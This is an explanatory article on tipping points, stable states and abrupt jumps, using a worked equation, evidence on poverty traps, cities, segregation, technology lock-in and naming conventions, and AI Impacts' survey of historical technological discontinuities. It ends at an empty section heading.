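# Tipping points and abrupt regime shifts in AI-driven economies and technologies

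## Stable states, tipping points and why fitted trends miss them

A tipping point is a level beyond which a system's own feedbacks move it to a different condition instead of returning it to its usual one. A regime shift is a lasting change in how a system behaves. Ecologists use the idea of tipping points to explain why clear lakes turn murky, climate researchers apply it to ice sheets, and social scientists apply it to panics, protests and the spread of new technologies. Artificial intelligence (AI) has brought these ideas into economic forecasting because several processes around AI run in loops. AI systems help to build better AI systems, and rising investment in AI can raise the expectations that attract more investment. Whether such loops have tipping points matters because many forecasts of AI and its economic effects are trend extrapolations, which continue a curve fitted to past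 values. Such a curve can fit every past value closely and still miss a jump completely.

*What Do You Mean, ‘Tipping Point’?* (van Nes, Arani and colleagues, 2016) traces the term to studies of racial segregation in US cities in the 1950s, where it meant the conditions under which white residents rapidly left a neighbourhood. The term stayed in that field for decades, then spread through climate science and ecology after Malcolm Gladwell's popular book *The Tipping Point* appeared in 2000. Researchers gave it narrower mathematical meanings. Some reserve it for a critical level of an outside condition, such as the flow of nutrients into a lake. Others use it for a critical state of the system itself, such as the size of an animal population after a hard winter. The term can cover both if the writer makes clear which is meant.

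### Feedback and stable states

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a change ends up strengthening or weakening itself. Negative feedback weakens the change. For example, when demand for a good exceeds supply, the price rises, which reduces demand (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023, *Key concepts*, in the Global Tipping Points Report).

Positive feedback strengthens a change, whether the change is good or bad. Lake Veluwe, a shallow lake in the Netherlands, had clear water for many years while the inflow of nutrients slowly grew. Then the water clouded until the underwater plants lacked light. The loss of plants made the water cloudier, which left even fewer plants, and in the late 1960s the lake turned murky, a state from which it was very hard to recover. Van Nes and colleagues point out that both links in this loop are negative (plants reduce cloudiness, and cloudiness reduces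 plants), but the loop as a whole is positive. It works just as well in the other direction, where more plants clear the water, which lets still more grow.

Most positive feedback never runs away, so finding a positive feedback loop is not enough to establish a tipping point. Whether the feedback runs away depends on the loop gain, g, which is how much change comes back after one turn of the loop for each unit that went in. The time one full turn takes, called the generation time, sets the pace. With g = 0.5, a push of 1 brings back 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and the total settles at 2. For any g between 0 and 1, the total for a push of 1 is 1/(1 − g). When g is above 1, each turn brings back more than the one before, and the change continues without any further push. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) cites observations that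 1 °C of Arctic warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of sea ice, and that the darker water then adds 0.3 to 0.5 °C of regional warming. If we treat that as a loop gain of 0.3 to 0.5, the original 1 °C grows to between 1.4 and 2 °C and then stops.

Where negative feedback dominates, a system has a stable state, which it returns to after a small disturbance. Lenton and colleagues give the example of a person tilting back in a chair, who drops upright again after a small tilt but ends up on the floor, which is also a stable state, after tilting too far. Between the two is a balance point, an unstable state in which the slightest nudge tips the person one way or the other. A system is bistable if it has two stable states under the same external conditions, and an observer has to know its history to tell which one it is in.

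### One equation, followed through a jump

A single short equation contains all of this:

dx/dt = p + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system (the cloudiness of a lake, say, on a scale with zero in the middle), p is an outside condition (the inflow of nutrients), and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. The term +x is the positive feedback, which pushes x away from zero more strongly the further out it is. The term −x³ is the negative feedback, which pushes x back towards zero, weakly at first but strongly enough to outweigh +x further out. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation with random noise added to explain sudden shifts in the climate.

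The system rests wherever the right-hand side equals zero, which for p = 0 happens at x = −1, 0 and +1. At x = −0.9 the right-hand side is −0.17, so x falls back towards −1. At x = −1.1 it is +0.23, so x rises back towards −1. The state at −1 is therefore stable, and by symmetry so is the state at +1. The state at 0 is unstable because at x = 0.1 the right-hand side is about +0.1, which pushes x further from zero.

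Now let p rise slowly, with the system starting in the low state.

| p | Low stable state | Unstable state | High stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | +1.09 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | +1.13 |
| 0.385 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.15 |
| 0.4 | none | none | +1.16 |

Suppose a forecaster has readings at p = 0.2 and p = 0.3 and wants to predict the state at p = 0.4. A straight line through the two readings, −0.88 and −0.79, gives about −0.70. A curve that also passes through the reading at p = 0 gives −0.67. The correct value is +1.16. As p rises, the low stable state and the unstable state move towards each other until they meet and vanish at p = 2√3/9 (about 0.385), which is called a fold. Above that value, the system can settle only in the high state.

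In the low state, x rises faster with p as the system approaches the fold, so the data contain some warning, but most of the steepening comes very late. The slope of x against p is 0.5 at the start, 1.2 at p = 0.3 and about 5 at p = 0.38. In noisy data, a forecaster could easily mistake the early steepening for ordinary acceleration, and none of the steepening indicates that the next stable state is at x = +1.16.

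The forecast's error is also slow to appear. With p held at 0.4, just past the fold, a system starting at −0.70, the value the straight line predicted, takes about ten time units to rise to −0.50. It then covers the remaining distance to +1 in fewer than seven. For those first ten units the forecast looks roughly right, although the stable state it was based on no longer exists.

If p is lowered back to 0.3, the system stays in the high state, which also exists there, at +1.13. Even at p = 0 it stays in the high state, resting at +1 instead of the −1 where it was before the jump. The high state vanishes in its own fold only when p falls below −0.385, and the system then drops back to the low state. This need to reverse a condition well past the point of the jump is called hysteresis. Restoring a murky lake usually means cutting nutrients far below the level at which the water clouded, as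 Abrams and colleagues note, or paying for other work such as removing the sediment.

Fitting trends to more data does not necessarily reveal a coming tipping point. In *Climate Response and Sensitivity*, Bastiaansen, Ashwin and von der Heydt (2022) ran a simple model of the Earth's energy balance in which the planet's reflectivity adjusts slowly to temperature. They abruptly doubled carbon dioxide in one run and quadrupled it in another, then fitted standard trends to successive 150-year windows. With doubled carbon dioxide, the model warmed by about 3 °C and settled. With quadrupled carbon dioxide, it also seemed to be settling and continued to warm very slowly, but around year 1500 it jumped to a final warming of about 72 °C. (The model is highly simplified and starts from a frozen climate, so the 72 °C is not a forecast for the real Earth.) The fits for the two runs looked much the same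 until about year 500. Only then did the fits to the quadrupled run begin to show signs of a problem, about a thousand years before the jump but long after most forecasters would have published their results.

As a system nears a fold, it also recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances (critical slowing down). Fitting a trend to the recovery rate is better than fitting one to x itself, but it is still extrapolation. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* that even a very good fit over a long period does not guarantee that the trend continues to the tipping point. They also describe a system with several folds, where data from before one fold cannot reliably predict the next.

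### Three routes to a jump

Most of the literature discusses jumps that occur when p rises slowly past the fold. This is called bifurcation-induced tipping, because a fold is one kind of bifurcation, which is any change in the number or stability of a system's states. A random shock can also cause a jump, as can a condition that changes too fast for the system to follow.

A shock can tip the system without any change in p by carrying it over the unstable state. At p = 0.2 the low state sits 0.67 below the unstable one, so the system slides back after a shock of +0.5. At p = 0.3 the gap has shrunk to 0.45, and the same shock sends the system to the high state. For this reason, when a system subject to random disturbances drifts towards a fold, one of them usually tips it before it gets there, as Lenton and colleagues note. A shock can also tip a system whose stability has not weakened at all.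 In that case, van Nes and colleagues observe, there is no earlier loss of resilience to detect.

The speed route is less intuitive, because no stable state has to vanish and no shock has to arrive. Keep p at 0 in the worked equation, and let all three states slide downwards together at a steady speed v. Measure the system's position from the moving midpoint and call it y. Then

dy/dt = v + y − y³

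which is the original equation with v in the place of p. At a speed of 0.3 the system trails a little behind its low state and otherwise copes. At any speed above 0.385 it cannot keep up, and it ends near the high state, although the low state existed the whole time. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, used the same change of viewpoint on a related equation to derive an exact critical speed. The margin can be thin. In a climate model that Fang and colleagues reproduce, the critical rate is about 0.175: the system copes with a rate of 0.16 and tips at 0.18. Lenton and colleagues offer some power cuts as a human example. Grid controllers switch on power stations to match rising demand, and a rise that they could have met over a longer period causes a blackout when it comes faster than they expect.

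Speed can also prevent a jump. If the condition passes the fold only briefly, a slow system may not have time to leave its current state. With p held at 0.4, the worked system takes about 14 time units to move from −0.70 to −0.21, and cutting p back to 0.2 within that time returns it to the low state. So the condition can cross the threshold before the system is committed to the jump, sometimes long before.

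The worked example is simplified to a single condition, p, and so has a single threshold. Real systems depend on several conditions at once, and the threshold for each one moves when the others change. A single critical number for a forest or an economy therefore holds only while the other conditions stay fixed. According to Abrams and colleagues, the Amazon forest might survive the loss of half its trees under one combination of temperature, rainfall and fire, but collapse after losing a fifth under another.

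### Four patterns that look alike

A jump between stable states appears on a chart as a gentle line followed by a steep one. Several other kinds of change look the same, though their causes have little in common.

| Pattern | Cause | Can it go back? | What a trend fitted beforehand shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump between stable states | A stable state vanishes, or the system leaves it, and positive feedback carries the system to another | Only after the condition has moved well past the level of the jump | A smooth slope, with neither the date of the jump nor the landing place |
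| Growth that feeds on itself | The larger the quantity, the faster it grows | Yes: growth turns to decline at the same threshold at which it began | The path, as long as the percentage growth rate holds; too low a path if that rate is rising |
| Steep part of an S-curve | Growth feeds on itself until it nears a ceiling | Yes: if the ceiling falls, the level follows it down | A straight line comes out too low, an exponential curve eventually far too high |
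| One-off jump from an invention | A change from outside, with no loop required | Yes, if people abandon the invention, which they seldom do | Nothing of the jump; the old slope often resumes from a new level |

Self-reinforcing growth and an S-curve are the same at first. An epidemic in which each patient infects four others sustains its own growth until most people have caught the disease, and all such growth eventually meets some limit. Suppose 1 per cent of people use a technology, its use at first doubles every year, and its ceiling is 100 per cent. On a standard S-curve, use reaches 7 per cent after three years and 39 per cent after six. Extending a straight line through years two and three would give 18 per cent in year six. Continued doubling would give 64 per cent in year six and an impossible 1,024 per cent in year ten, when the true figure is 91 per cent. The S-curve has no tipping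 point because its only stable state is the ceiling.

Early data also don't settle whether growth has a ceiling. Bastiaansen and colleagues compared mathematical curves that start out almost identically, including one that levels off at 4 and another that grows without limit. At time 10, these two are at 2.73 and 2.74. They reach 3.6 and 4.7 at time 100, and 4 and 150 at time 500. The difference comes from one very slow component that barely shows up in short records. A related question, whether the percentage growth rate itself will rise, is central to models of AI research.

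A late surge does not prove there was a fold, either. Bastiaansen and colleagues ran their climate model again with quadrupled carbon dioxide, but changed one setting so that the fold disappeared. The model still warmed gently for centuries and then warmed rapidly.

Researchers disagree about how much of this to call tipping. Van Nes and colleagues would use the term wherever accelerating change from positive feedback drives a system to a new state, which would include many S-curves. Abrams and colleagues require three properties: feedback strong enough to sustain itself, a threshold, and persistence after the initial push ends. The spread of smartphones fails their test because it had network effects and lock-in but no sharp threshold. The broad definition is closer to ordinary speech, but the strict one is more useful for forecasting because it separates changes that people could undo by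 restoring the old conditions from changes that would persist even then.

Inventions complicate the sorting because an invention can also be the push that tips a bistable system. In the worked equation, an invention that suddenly raises p from 0.1 to 0.2 moves x from −0.95 to −0.88, and abandoning the invention returns x to −0.95. When p starts at 0.3, the same increase of 0.1 moves x from −0.79 to +1.16, and abandoning the invention lowers x only to +1.13.

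## Evidence that economies and societies can settle in more than one state

The worked equation has two stable states because of the terms it contains. Nobody can write down the equation for a village, a city or the keyboard market, so researchers have to look for a second stable state in data. A lasting difference between two groups is not enough to show that one exists. A landless labourer and a prosperous farmer in the same village may be in two stable states of one system, or each may be in the only state that their health, skills and family allow. The system has two stable states only if the labourer, given the farmer's starting point, would have remained prosperous.

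Economists mostly test for more than one stable state in two ways. They plot where people end up against where they started and look for a threshold in the curve, or they find a large, temporary shock and check whether its effects outlast it.

### Poverty traps

In a poverty trap, poverty itself keeps people poor. For example, a day labourer who owns nothing earns too little to save for a cow that would raise her income. *Do Poverty Traps Exist?* (Kraay and McKenzie, 2014) uses a textbook growth model to explain why such a loop may trap nobody. Suppose a country saves little until its capital per person passes some threshold, and saves more after that. If growth at the low saving rate stalls before the threshold, the country stays poor. With a slightly lower threshold, the same country would grow past it unaided and have only one stable state.

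Most countries seem to have grown steadily rather than been caught in a poverty trap. Income per person in Burundi, Haiti and Nicaragua barely changed between 1960 and 2010 (Haiti's went from $1,512 to $1,411), but Kraay and McKenzie found few cases like these. Among 110 countries, the poorest fifth in 1960 grew by 2.2 per cent a year over the next half-century, slightly faster than the overall average of 1.9 per cent. At that pace, the median country in the poorest fifth would need about 45 years to reach the 1960 income of the richest country in the next fifth. Most countries should therefore grow past the income threshold of a trap, unless it is very high. Kraay and McKenzie concluded that traps are rare and mostly confined to remote or otherwise disadvantaged areas.

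The usual test for households is the transition curve, which plots assets some years from now against assets today. Assets grow where the curve is above the chart's diagonal, shrink where it is below, and stay the same where the two cross. If the curve crosses the diagonal once, from above, all households move towards the same level of assets. If there is a trap and the curve is smooth, it is S-shaped and crosses three times: at a low stable level, an unstable threshold, and a high stable level. The curve crosses the diagonal from below at the threshold, so households just short of it lose assets while those just past it gain them.

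Early studies found no such threshold in China, Russia or Hungary, but found signs of one in South Africa and in remote parts of Kenya and Madagascar. *Poverty Traps* (Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed 55 herding households in Ethiopia for 17 years and put the threshold at 15 to 20 cattle, the smallest herd with which a family can migrate to better pasture. All these studies had very few households to observe near the threshold, because it is an unstable state that households tend to move away from. Those few may also differ from their neighbours in ability or luck.

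Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, overcame the shortage of households near the threshold. Wealth in the villages they studied clustered around two levels, about $15 and about $35,000 of productive assets, with hardly any households in between. In 2007 BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation, offered very poor women in a randomly chosen half of the study areas a one-off gift of assets worth about $490 at local purchasing power, along with training and some temporary support. Of these women, 91 per cent chose a cow. The gift moved more than 3,000 households into the gap between the two levels.

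Four years later the transition curve was S-shaped and crossed the diagonal from below at 9,309 taka ($504), slightly more than the price of a typical cow. Women who were still below that level after the gift lost 14 per cent of their assets on average over the four years, while women above it gained 16 per cent. About a third of the women fell short, mostly by a small margin. The typical gift was about $16 below the threshold, roughly the price of a cart or a shed. Balboni and colleagues suspect that the threshold exists because a cow may not be profitable for an owner who cannot shelter it or carry its milk to a distant market. Women in these villages cannot rent a cart for one day a week. By 2018 the gap between the women who had started above the threshold and the rest had widened.

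The main objection is that the women who started above the threshold were not chosen at random. The study randomised which areas received cows, but not which women already owned a cart. In *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026) reanalysed the data and found two problems.

One issue is the conversion of assets to logarithms. At the four-year survey, 8.4 per cent of households reported no productive assets. Because zero has no logarithm, Balboni and colleagues divided assets by 1,000 and added 1 before taking logs. The divisor matters when, for example, ten households start with 10,000 taka each, and nine rise to 13,000 while one falls to zero.

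| How assets (x) enter the average | Average change for the ten households |
|---|---|
| x | +17 per cent |
| log(x/10,000 + 1) | +0.06 |
| log(x/1,000 + 1) | −0.02 |
| log(x + 1) | −0.68 |

A smaller divisor gives the one ruined household more weight, until the group as a whole appears to decline. The same happens in the Bangladeshi data. Karlan and colleagues found that in plain taka, or with a divisor of 10,000, the curve lies above the diagonal everywhere, so households at every starting level gain on average. With a divisor of 1,000 the curve crosses the diagonal, and with log(x + 1) it lies below the diagonal everywhere.

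The other problem is that Balboni and colleagues valued each gift at the local price of a cow, which varied from place to place. Of the 1,549 women who owned nothing beforehand, about half were above the threshold solely because cows cost more where they lived. Those areas were generally wealthier, with more schooling and less river erosion, and poor households there accumulated assets faster even in villages that had not yet received any cows. When Karlan and colleagues split the sample by cow price, the steep part of the curve disappeared in both halves. They also found no convincing threshold in seven similar programmes in Africa, Asia and Latin America, although they accept that noisy data or gifts of the wrong size could hide one.

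In a 2026 reply also titled *Why do people stay poor?*, Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues concede that an S-shaped curve does not prove there is a trap when households differ in ways the data do not record. Suppose some households drift towards assets of 2 and others towards 20, each closing half the distance every period, so that nobody faces a threshold. If four-fifths of the households now at 8 are drifting towards 2, that group's average falls to 6.8 in the next period. If four-fifths of the households now at 12 are drifting towards 20, their average rises to 14.2. The average curve therefore crosses the diagonal from below somewhere between 8 and 12, although no household has a tipping point there. They add that mixing different types of household can also hide a real trap.

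Balboni and colleagues now base their argument on lasting divergence. If every household had a single stable state, the effect of one gift would fade, but the gap they measured at four years had widened by year eleven. The untreated villages joined the programme after the four-year survey, however, so the wider gap at year eleven is between women above and below the threshold, all of whom had received the gift. Local conditions could distort that comparison.

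Both sides agree that the programme produced large average gains and that households differ. Jee's *Escaping the Poverty Trap* builds those differences into a model fitted to 27 randomised transfer programmes in 17 countries. Bandiera and colleagues report that the model implies 59 per cent of households were below their local threshold but only about 25 per cent were trapped, partly because some of the others could save enough to cross it. (Three of the four reviewers also worked on the Bangladesh study.) The evidence for one threshold shared by a whole population is therefore weak, and the better evidence that some households face one depends on the model. The gain from escaping may also be smaller than the word "trap" suggests, because households in both stable states in Bangladesh were very poor. McKenzie points out in Development Impact's *The dangers of taking theory too literally*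 that the upper state was about $800 of assets, against $410 in the lower one.

### Cities after a shock

Firms go where there are workers and customers, and workers go where there are firms. If this feedback loop is strong enough, a place could be large or small simply because of its past. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, tested this with the Allied bombing of Japan, which destroyed nearly half the buildings in 66 cities. The bombing was a temporary shock, and the damage varied greatly from city to city. If Japanese cities had nearby tipping points, some of the worst-hit should have stayed small, but most returned to their old place in the size ranking within about 15 years. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki eventually returned to their pre-war growth paths.

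This is good evidence that city sizes are robust, but it does not rule out a second stable state. As in the worked equation, the bombing may have been too small a shock to push the cities past an unstable state. It also left harbours, railway routes and land titles mostly intact, and people still expected Osaka to return to what it had been.

Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied the opposite case, in which cities remained after their original advantage vanished. Rivers in the eastern United States drop to the coastal plain over rapids along a geological boundary called the fall line. Boats had to stop there, and people carried goods around the rapids, a practice called portage. Towns such as Richmond, Virginia, and Augusta, Georgia, grew up at these points. Canals and railways made portage unnecessary in the nineteenth century. If each site had only one stable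 size, set by its natural advantages, the towns should have shrunk towards the size of their neighbours. More than a century later, the old portage sites were still much more densely populated than other places along the same rivers or the fall line.

Bleakley and Lin found no sign that the effect faded as the old houses and roads wore out, which suggests that people did not stay just because they had already paid for them. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the sites have some other advantage that nobody has measured, such as a good place for a bridge. Comparing neighbouring places along one river makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

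The Japanese and American results are compatible. A city with two possible stable sizes and a strong feedback loop would recover from bombing and would also persist after the original reason for it was gone. But the Japanese result is equally consistent with each city having a single stable size set by geography, so the portage towns provide most of the evidence for more than one stable state.

Regional development programmes, several of which Bandiera and colleagues review, offer a third version of the test, with a large temporary push upwards. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which began in 1933, built dams and roads and invested in industry in a poor part of the American South. When the funding ended, the gains in farm employment reversed, but manufacturing employment kept rising. In southern Italy, a programme ran from 1950 to 1992, and 20 years after it closed, manufacturing and services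 employment was still 28 per cent higher in the places it had supported. These effects outlasted the funding, but the dams and roads remained too, so conditions did not fully return to what they had been. Some of the growth also came at the expense of other regions. For the Tennessee Valley, the researchers estimate that losses elsewhere cancelled out all the gains from clustering, though the infrastructure still raised national output.

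### Neighbourhoods

Racial segregation gave the tipping point its name, but tipping in neighbourhoods has proved surprisingly hard to demonstrate. In the model the economist Thomas Schelling developed around 1970, each white family has a limit to the share of minority neighbours it will accept. When the least tolerant families leave and minority families replace them, the minority share rises past the limit of the next families, who leave in turn. Neighbourhoods that are nearly all-white or nearly all-minority are stable, and mixed ones move towards one of those two states.

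Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, looked for the threshold in census data on US neighbourhoods from 1970 to 2000. They estimated a separate tipping point for each city. Because anyone who searches noisy data for the sharpest break will find one, even if there is no real threshold, they located the break using some of each city's neighbourhoods and measured its size using the rest. In most cities, the growth of the white population dropped abruptly once the minority share passed a point between 5 and 20 per cent. This point was higher in cities where white residents expressed more tolerant views, as Schelling's account would predict.

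Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, used census data for the same decades and reached the opposite conclusion. He applied the logic of the transition curve, checking whether neighbourhoods with different starting points changed as Schelling's model predicts, rather than looking for a break. In that model, white residents leave mixed neighbourhoods and stay in very white ones. Easterly found more white flight from neighbourhoods that began with a high share of white residents than from mixed ones.

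The two findings can both be right. White families may react sharply once the minority share passes a certain level, even if the neighbourhood does not have two stable states. An abrupt change in the rate of departure is evidence of a threshold in behaviour. Bistability also requires that, of two neighbourhoods with the same housing, schools and incomes, one could stay mostly white and the other mostly minority indefinitely, only because their pasts differed, and a break in ten-year growth rates cannot establish this.

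### Lock-in of technical standards

Technical standards are a clearer example of a feedback loop, because the benefit of using one often depends directly on how many others use it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how small accidents can then decide which technology wins. In the model, two kinds of buyer arrive one at a time, in random order and in equal numbers on average. One kind prefers technology A and the other prefers B. Each buyer also gains from every earlier buyer who chose the same technology.

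Suppose buyers choose in turn between technologies A and B, and each buyer is equally likely to prefer either one. A buyer's preferred technology is worth an extra 9.5 units to them, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 unit to its value. Until one technology leads by 10 adopters, buyers follow their own preference, so A's lead over B moves up or down by one at random. Once A leads by 10, even buyers who prefer B choose A, and A's lead can only grow. The same happens for B if it gets 10 ahead. On average, it takes 10² = 100 buyers for one technology to reach this lead, and each is equally likely to get there first. If earlier adopters added no value, buyers would always follow their own preference, and market shares would settle near half and half.

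The winner need not be the better technology. In another of Arthur's examples, all buyers have the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after that. After 50 adoptions A is worth 15, but B would have been worth 19 after the same number.

The QWERTY keyboard became the standard example of this outcome. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) argued that typists learned the layout because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of work.

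In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined that evidence and found it weak. The Navy study had serious design flaws, and August Dvorak, who held a patent on the rival layout, appeared to have been involved in it. In a 1956 US government study, typists retrained on Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed. If Dvorak's layout offers little or no advantage, QWERTY's survival can be explained without a market failure.

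This objection is strong against the claim that the market chose badly, but it has little bearing on bistability, because two standards can both be stable whether or not one is better. Bandiera and colleagues mention the convention of driving on one side of the road, where each driver does best by following everyone else and neither side makes anyone poorer. Britain and Japan drive on the left and the United States on the right, with much the same cars. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, when the government moved all traffic to the right in a single night, and it has stayed there without further effort.

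### Conventions in the laboratory

Experimenters can start the same small society several times, which history seldom allows. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited people into ten online groups. Members met in changing pairs and earned money if they both gave the same name to a picture of a face. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added activists who always used a different name. The old name survived when activists made up less than about a quarter of the group, but most of the other members switched when the share was about a quarter or more.

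A short calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose each ordinary member remembers the last 12 names that partners used and repeats whichever was more common, choosing at random after a tie. If activists make up 20 per cent of a large group, fewer than 2 per cent of the ordinary members use the new name at any moment. If activists make up 24 per cent, about 7 per cent of ordinary members use it. At 25 per cent, the old convention is no longer a stable state, and the new name spreads to almost everyone. This is a fold, as in the worked equation, with the share of activists in place of p. If the activists left after the takeover, the new name would persist, because the remaining members would remember almost nothing but that name.

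In the same calculation, the threshold rises from a quarter to roughly a third if members remember the last 30 names instead of 12. People also had little reason to defend a name they had learned minutes earlier, and nobody knows how far the result applies to conventions that involve money, identity or law.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game with groups of AI agents, each driven by a large language model that received a record of its recent rounds. Baronchelli worked on both studies. Shared names emerged without central coordination, and committed minorities could overturn them, though the size of the minority needed varied widely with the model and the name already in place. Some names won much more often than others, even when individual agents showed no initial preference between them.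 In terms of the worked equation, the two stable states were not equally deep, so moving a group away from a favoured name took a much larger push than moving it towards one. Each group consisted of copies of a single model from 2023 or 2024, so these thresholds may not hold for newer systems or mixed groups.

### What a convincing test needs

The most persuasive of these studies compare systems that face the same conditions but have different histories, and find that their outcomes stay different. If the conditions differ, each system may have only one stable state, as cow prices suggest for Bangladesh. If the histories did not differ by chance or by design, whatever caused them may also have caused the outcomes. And if researchers measure the difference too early, the systems may still be slowly returning to the same state.

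| Case | Same conditions? | Histories that differ by chance or design? | Lasting difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows in Bangladesh | Doubtful across the threshold | For the gift, but not for earlier assets | Eleven years, only four of them with an untreated comparison |
| Bombed Japanese cities | Largely | Yes | No, most recovered in about 15 years |
| US portage towns | Roughly, between nearby sites | Yes, through an advantage that later vanished | More than a century |
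| US neighbourhoods | Not shown | No | Not shown |
| Side of the road | Yes, for practical purposes | Yes, largely through old customs and government decisions | Decades to centuries |
| Naming game | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Only within a short session |

The evidence for more than one stable state is clearest where people gain directly from matching each other's choices, as with road rules and naming conventions. It is much less certain for household wealth and national income, where many feedback loops operate at once and people have several ways to escape poverty.

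## How often technology and economic growth have left their past trends

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for sudden breaks from past trends to help judge whether AI progress might be abrupt. It measured each jump by how many years early the progress arrived. In an example from its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 adds 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

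AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it was at least ten years and large if at least a hundred. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point definitely departed from it. A long stall followed by a catch-up does not count, because the progress did not arrive early (AI Impacts, 2019).

Nuclear weapons are one of the largest departures from a past trend. Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives went from about half the power of TNT per kilogram to about twice its power, which is one doubling every 500 years. The bombs of 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes just over 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and estimates about 7,000 years. Other ways of drawing the earlier trend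 still give more than 3,000.

The jump is hard to see in costs. AI Impacts estimates that an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars and excluding the initial cost of the Manhattan Project. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton, not counting the rest of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that, per death, nuclear bombing cost about as much as firebombing during the war but a tenth as much by 1950.

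The chain reaction inside a nuclear bomb has a tipping point. Below a critical mass of fissile material, each splitting atom causes fewer than one other to split on average, and the reaction dies out. Above it, the loop gain exceeds 1 and the reaction grows. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that this is separate from the jump in explosive power, which came from the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy. The invention of nuclear weapons caused a one-off jump that could not be predicted from the past trend in explosives, but most physicists thought such weapons plausible from about 1939, according to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*.

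### Ten large jumps

By April 2020, AI Impacts had examined 37 trends (38 in some of its counts). Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported that ten events caused large, robust jumps and five caused moderate, robust ones. Another 48 caused jumps that were less certain because the earlier trend was noisy, short or irregular.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
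|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
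| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

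This is not a frequency for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It asked for suggestions online, offered a bounty for them and searched for images of abrupt graphs. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump, and AI Impacts treats that share as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. (The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years.)

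On average, a trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, a trend would have about a 2 per cent chance of such a jump in the next 20 years. The choice of trends makes this figure too high for technology in general. But most of the jumps happened after 1800, so an average over millennia may be too low for a modern trend.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve a researcher compares it with. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the percentage growth rate of the Royal Navy's largest ships had been rising, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that continues this acceleration. That curve would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, but nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

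Four of the ten events were records for crossing the Atlantic, and Grace's explanation shows how smooth progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, so if it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of ships. Planes gained the necessary range only in 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as liners. Similarly, a ballistic missile cannot cross the Atlantic unless it travels at thousands of miles per hour. Someone could have predicted that jump by tracking rockets separately, but not from the record for crossing the Atlantic alone.

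Jumps were also more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, including the less certain ones, against 0.7 for all other trends. One likely reason is that builders can greatly improve one feature by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun, for example, fired shells 25 miles high, but they were small and only accurate enough to hit a city. Two other large jumps followed new physics. In one case, physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but a material discovered in 1987 superconducted above 90.

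The pace of progress often changes after a jump. Twenty of the trends had a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and in 14 of them the pace also changed sharply at one of the jumps. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes of pace a quick observation that needs checking. Progress can also slow after a jump. After the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built a taller structure for nearly four thousand years.

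### How the stagnant state could vanish

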